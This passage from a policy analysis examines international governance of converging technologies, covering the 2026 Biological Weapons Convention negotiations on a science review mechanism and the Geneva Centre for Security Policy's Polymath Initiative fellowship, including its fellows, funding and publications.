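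Having many forums also favours states with enough staff to attend them all. At the BWC talks in August 2026, five small groups met on the same day, and some smaller delegations told CBW Events privately that they could not follow everything. Several had only one person available most of the time. New forums for AI, neurotechnology and synthetic biology would add to that burden. Powerful states can also move an issue to whichever forum suits them, as rich countries did when they shifted intellectual property towards the World Trade Organization over poorer countries' protests. Campaigners sometimes benefit from moving an issue too, as supporters of a landmine ban did when they left a slow forum and obtained a treaty elsewhere.

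Coordination among existing bodies might bring many of the benefits of a central body with less risk. They could share experts, hold joint reviews and amend their rules when these conflict. Cihon and colleagues warn that such cooperation may take a long time to develop. Separate trade agreements took decades to grow together into the World Trade Organization. Before states decide on a central organisation for AI, Cihon and colleagues recommend tracking whether AI bodies contradict one another, whether they cooperate and whether anyone fills the gaps. These checks would be sensible for converging technologies too, provided somebody is responsible for them. For AI, Cihon and colleagues suggest an OECD observatory or the UN's coordination board. It is less obvious who should make the checks for AI, biology and neurotechnology together.

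### The biological weapons review mechanism in late 2026

States were already negotiating one of the panel's proposals. In 2022 the BWC's members decided to develop a mechanism to review relevant science and technology but left its design to a working group. An earlier CBW Events report describes how negotiators removed more and more detail from the text in the final week to reach agreement. The conference urged the group to finish before the end of 2025, but the group missed that date.

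The International Science Council (2025) recommended a dedicated advisory body to monitor science continuously and look ahead for new risks. By August 2026 negotiators had settled much of the design. A Review Group would report to members every year, with a compilation for the review conference every five years, and temporary working groups could take up particular subjects. The experts would act as individuals, not for their governments. A UN transcript of the session includes a draft paragraph under which the review conference would decide whether to renew the mechanism's mandate.

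States still disagreed about the role of consensus, the regional and gender balance of the experts, and what to do about an expert who hides a conflict of interest. The dispute over consensus may matter most, since a single government might be able to block an unwelcome warning. According to CBW Events, states had formally or informally agreed on 93.5% of the draft report after the August session, but no state is bound by its agreement to any part until all accept the whole.

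This makes the science mechanism depend on disputes that have little to do with scientific advice. The same report covers verification, assistance and trade restrictions, and negotiators have deliberately made the text on the science mechanism mirror the text on a second mechanism for international cooperation. Some importing states want to challenge refusals to export biological goods to them, while exporters want to keep the final say. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), an article from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes this issue as still deeply contested even as the science mechanism advanced. A broader regime for several technologies would create many more opportunities for such delays.

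The negotiators are aware of convergence. The group's chair, Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer of Brazil, opened the August session by citing reports of AI designing viruses unknown in nature, and said that the convergence of AI and biology was creating new security challenges. The members of this specialised treaty still have no standing body to assess that combination.

The mechanism was still among the recommendations under discussion when the working group's last scheduled session opened on December 7, 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. Even if the negotiators agree, the 2027 review conference would have to adopt it. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Some delegates have begun discussing a move to another forum. Guthrie suggests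 the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons and has no provisions on international cooperation that would require a second mechanism.

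## The Polymath Initiative: design, fellows and results

The GCSP tries to reduce silo thinking through a fellowship rather than through treaties. According to its *The Polymath Initiative* page, the centre started the fellowship in May 2021. It presented the programme to the public that December in an online panel moderated by Rickli. In the GCSP's *Webinar “The Good, the Bad and The Ugly”* (2021), he calls for people who understand technology, policymaking and the wider effects on society, whom the GCSP calls "translators".

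A polymath normally masters several subjects, but the GCSP uses "polymath thinking" more modestly to mean scholars' awareness of the ethical, security and governance implications of new technology. A synthetic biologist who learns how arms control works would qualify without studying any other technology. The programme therefore addresses the science-policy silo directly, but addresses the technology silo only if fellows from different fields learn from one another.

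### How the fellowship works

Candidates need strong technical expertise in AI, cybersecurity, neurotechnology or synthetic biology, and a willingness to explain their work to people outside their field. The fellowship lasts two years. In the first, fellows attend and contribute to the GCSP's courses, workshops and events, where they learn about global governance, ethics and international security. In the second, they can write for the GCSP's publications. They have access to its network of experts and alumni throughout.

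The GCSP expects fellows to become influential in their own scientific fields and to argue there for polymath thinking, so they have to explain policy concerns to scientists as well as science to policymakers. A fellow might write a paper for diplomats, for example, or persuade laboratory colleagues to drop a dangerous experiment. Persuading colleagues might matter more, but it would rarely show up in a list of publications.

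Ten people appear to have held the fellowship so far:

| Period | AI | Synthetic biology | Neurotechnology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–2023 | Sandra Scott-Hayward, Queen's University Belfast | Kevin Esvelt, MIT | Ricardo Chavarriaga, Zürich University of Applied Sciences | None |
| 2023–2025 | Barry O'Sullivan, University College Cork | Kate Adamala, University of Minnesota | Renaud Jolivet, Maastricht University | None |
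| Current fellows, late 2026 | Nicole Nichols, Palo Alto Networks | Alexandre Persat, EPFL in Lausanne | Katherine Bassil, University Medical Center Utrecht | Fred Heiding, Menlo Park Intelligence |

The GCSP's profiles of the current fellows don't give dates, but their fields match the four places it announced for 2025–2027. The GCSP's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) says fundraising allowed it to add two fellows, one in AI and one in AI and cyber security.

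Quantum computing is the only one of Rickli's five technologies without a fellowship. The GCSP's cyber programme, which is separate from Rickli's, studied quantum cyber risk with the consulting firm Deloitte in 2025. But the Initiative has no fellow who specialises in quantum computing, even though the lattice results of November 2026 involved AI, quantum computing and cryptography together. Two of its fellows, by contrast, cover both AI and cyber security. According to the GCSP's *Dr Nicole Nichols* page, the AI fellow is an engineer in machine learning security, and the cybersecurity fellow also works on AI-powered attacks. Companies already assess these two technologies together, so the Initiative is probably least likely to find something there that others have missed.

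### Who pays for it

The Didier and Martine Primat Foundation has supported the Initiative since 2021. It paid for all three places in the first cohort and is paying for two of the four in 2025–2027. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker within the effective altruism movement's EA Funds, funded the other two. These are probably the two places that the annual report describes as additional.

The Long-Term Future Fund has since closed. One of its managers explains in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that many other funders have entered AI safety since 2017 and that the managers want to work on other things. EA Funds launched a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, in August 2026, according to Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* page.

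The new fund is less suited to supporting the whole programme. EA Funds says the fund will mainly back early-stage projects on AI safety and governance, usually with grants below $150,000, and for now will cover biosecurity only where it overlaps with AI. A fellowship on AI and biology might qualify if the GCSP could present it as a new project. The requirement for an overlap with AI would even encourage the joint work Rickli wants. A neurotechnology fellow with no link to AI would need other funding.

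### What the fellows have written

Esvelt's *Delay, Detect, Defend*, which the GCSP published in November 2022, comes closest of the fellows' work to Rickli's case for a risk-based approach. Its subtitle refers to a future in which thousands of people can release new pandemics. The GCSP's *In focus* article on synthetic biology had already cited Esvelt on this danger in April 2022. The article argued that cheap DNA synthesis and the spread of methods for assembling viruses increase the number of people who could do harm, and that research meant to predict the next pandemic might teach someone how to start one.

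As his title indicates, Esvelt proposes to delay the spread of the capability, detect outbreaks early and defend people against infection. Detection and defence would also help against a natural pandemic or a laboratory accident, which is close to what Rickli and Vllasi mean by resilience. Yet the danger comes mainly from progress within biology. AI could make it worse, but Esvelt's argument does not depend on AI.

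The best-known publication by a fellow is also about biology. In December 2024 Adamala and others published *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life*, a warning in the journal *Science*, and a longer technical report on mirror bacteria. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right glove, but organisms generally use only one. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to stop it. Co-authors wrote on the news site allAfrica that mirror life, if created, could devastate ecosystems and food supplies around the world.

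Adamala kept working on engineered cells. In February 2025 she and six co-authors published *Safeguarding the Benefits of Synthetic Cell Engineering* through Rice University, and that August she and Liyam Chitayat wrote in *Foreign Affairs* about the promise and peril of a new technology. The February paper's title points to a practical difficulty with any such warning, how to rule out dangerous organisms without stopping useful research on artificial cells.

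The mirror-life warning is a good example of translation, since scientists publicly described a danger in their own area before it existed. It does little to show why technologies need joint assessment, though, because specialists could see the risk by studying synthetic biology alone. Rickli doesn't deny that single technologies can be dangerous, but the case suggests that some of the worst risks may lie well within one field, and a programme devoted to combinations of technologies might pay less attention to them.

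Jolivet's *The Future Interface of Neurotechnologies, Security and Drone Warfare*, which the GCSP published in August 2025, does cross fields. Its subject overlaps with the gap that Mantellassi and Madziwa found in how the UN talks on autonomous weapons address operators who use brain-computer interfaces.

Such work is unusual among the fellows' publications. The GCSP's list for the Initiative has 43 items, but ten are by Rickli and date from before 2021, and only 14 have a fellow as an author. Judging by titles, a crude guide to content, three of the 14 join two technologies: Jolivet's paper, Scott-Hayward's *Securing AI-Based Security Systems* (2022) and a newspaper article by Persat. Drones are not among Rickli's five technologies, so a stricter count is two. The list has no publication co-written by fellows from different fields, and none by O'Sullivan. Persat is the only current fellow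 with an entry so far, though the others may still have a year or so to write.

In October 2026, the Swiss newspaper *Le Temps* published Persat's article "Biological Weapons: AI-Related Fears Risk Distracting Us from the Real Danger". It is one of the few publications by a fellow about a combination of technologies, and it plays that combination down. This is awkward for Rickli's argument but reflects well on the programme, because a fellow evidently feels free to disagree with its founder's emphasis. Persat's next paper for the GCSP, in November, was on synthetic biology and antimicrobial resistance.

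Rickli and his colleagues at the GCSP have written more directly about combinations of technologies than the fellows have. Besides the article with Vllasi, Rickli published a chapter on neurotechnology and AI with Marcello Ienca in 2021. A generalist may be better placed to write about several technologies than a specialist who spends two years learning about policy.

### Bringing scientists and policymakers together

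The Initiative's events combine fields more often than its publications do. In August 2024 it helped organise a conference on synthetic biology and generative AI with the Partnership for Peace Consortium. A month later, three fellows from different fields sat together on the REAIM panel on convergence.

The Polymath Initiative has also run workshops during Geneva's annual science diplomacy week. Heilprin (2025), in *Day 3*, describes one in which scientists and policymakers swapped roles to discuss lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. Rickli, who leads the GCSP's delegation to the UN expert talks on these weapons, ran the workshop with Tobias Knappe. Knappe coordinates the Initiative, according to the World Economic Forum's *Tobias Knappe* page.

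The scientists who played policymakers began by reading the materials and talking in small groups. They asked Knappe to lead the discussion, but he declined, so several participants with backgrounds in business and policy took over. The group proposed tiered regulation in case a complete ban proved impossible. The policymakers who played scientists started by discussing policy options and politics, as they would have done in their own jobs. They considered only later how a ban might affect their research funding, whether scientists could build fail-safes and who would be to blame if a weapon made a mistake. They hoped it would not be the scientists.

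The exercise shows how strong professional habits are. The policymakers needed time to stop thinking like policymakers, and when they did, they noticed incentives that a diplomat could easily overlook, such as a researcher's fear of losing a grant. What the scientists learned about policymaking is less clear, because people who already knew about policy led their discussion. Heilprin does not report any test of whether participants understood each other better afterwards. The topic was also a single application of AI, so participants swapped roles between science and policy but not between scientific fields.

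In a talk to the same group, Rickli said that people also fail to anticipate these dangers because they are used to linear change, while technologies now improve exponentially. This problem is separate from silos. If speed is the main difficulty, an expert in one fast-moving field could warn policymakers effectively without knowing about the others, which makes the Initiative's choice of specialists look more sensible.

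At the 2026 REAIM summit, the Initiative held a panel on agentic AI, meaning AI systems that plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Rickli and Knappe also published a GCSP paper that April on the security and military implications of these systems. Agentic AI is closer to a single technology than the 2024 panel's subject was. But an AI agent can still bring technologies together, for example by operating laboratory equipment or breaking into a computer network, so the topic doesn't necessarily mean the Initiative has moved away from convergence.

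### Did the fellowship make a difference?

Most of the fellows were prominent before they arrived, and several were already translating between science and policy. Esvelt is best known for inventing gene drives that use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to spread a genetic change through a wild species. According to the GCSP's *Dr Kevin M. Esvelt* page, he and his colleagues chose to describe the technology publicly and call for safeguards before they tested it. Adamala co-founded Build-a-Cell, an international network of synthetic-cell researchers, according to the GCSP's *Dr Kate Adamala* page. Jolivet had served on the board of the Initiative for Science in Europe, according to the GCSP's *Dr Renaud Jolivet* page. In 2024 he published an article on the lessons of his first decade in European science policy, so he must have started that work long before his fellowship.

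The current group is similar. Heiding regularly briefs the US Congress and advises foreign governments, according to the GCSP's *Dr Fred Heiding* page. The GCSP's *Dr Katherine Bassil* page says that Bassil is a neuroscientist who became a neuroethicist and founded a platform to teach the public about neuroethics. Persat trained in chemical and mechanical engineering before he turned to molecular biology, according to the GCSP's *Dr Alexandre Persat* page.

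Choosing such people makes good work more likely, but it also makes it hard to tell how much the programme contributed, since they might have done the same work without it. The mirror-life warning is the clearest example. Adamala was a fellow at the time, but she was one of many authors and already a leader in the field, and the warning would very probably have appeared without the GCSP.

The fellowship can more plausibly take credit for the seven of the 14 publications that the GCSP itself published. Scott-Hayward, an expert on computer networks, wrote two of them, one on securing AI-based security systems and one on satellite and other non-terrestrial networks as critical infrastructure. Chavarriaga wrote another with Rickli and Federico Mantellassi, on the international governance of neurotechnology. The GCSP gave them an editor, a series that security officials read and, in Chavarriaga's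 case, co-authors who work in policy, though they might have written something similar elsewhere. This support is a real contribution, but a fairly small one for a programme in its sixth year.

Neither the GCSP's description of the programme nor the annual report's entry on it includes an evaluation. The annual report mostly gives counts of activities. Rickli's department gave more than 50 presentations and more than 50 interviews in 2025, and his article with Vllasi had more than 2,400 views, the most of any in its journal. These figures measure the reach of the department, and especially of Rickli, but not whether any fellow changed a policy or a laboratory's practice. The report says that policymakers working on Ukraine reportedly use a guide to ceasefires, a separate GCSP project, but it makes no comparable claim about the fellows' work.

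The GCSP would probably reply that this view is too short-term. Its leaders write in the annual report that "we do not think in short cycles, but in long-term perspectives", and they stress the professional relationships that form at the centre. The Initiative's stated goal is a community of scholars, so a former fellow who helps a foreign ministry in 2032 would count as a success, and one that nobody could have predicted from a list of publications. The GCSP could add that it never promised to turn a biologist into an expert on quantum computing.

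This is a fair defence of choosing specialists, but a weaker reason not to measure anything. Ten fellows are too few for statistical analysis, but the GCSP could ask each of them, before the fellowship and a few years after it, which officials they advise and which researchers outside their field they work with. It could also ask those officials whether the advice changed a decision. The GCSP could make the programme a better test of Rickli's main idea by requiring two fellows from different fields to write a paper together in their second year.
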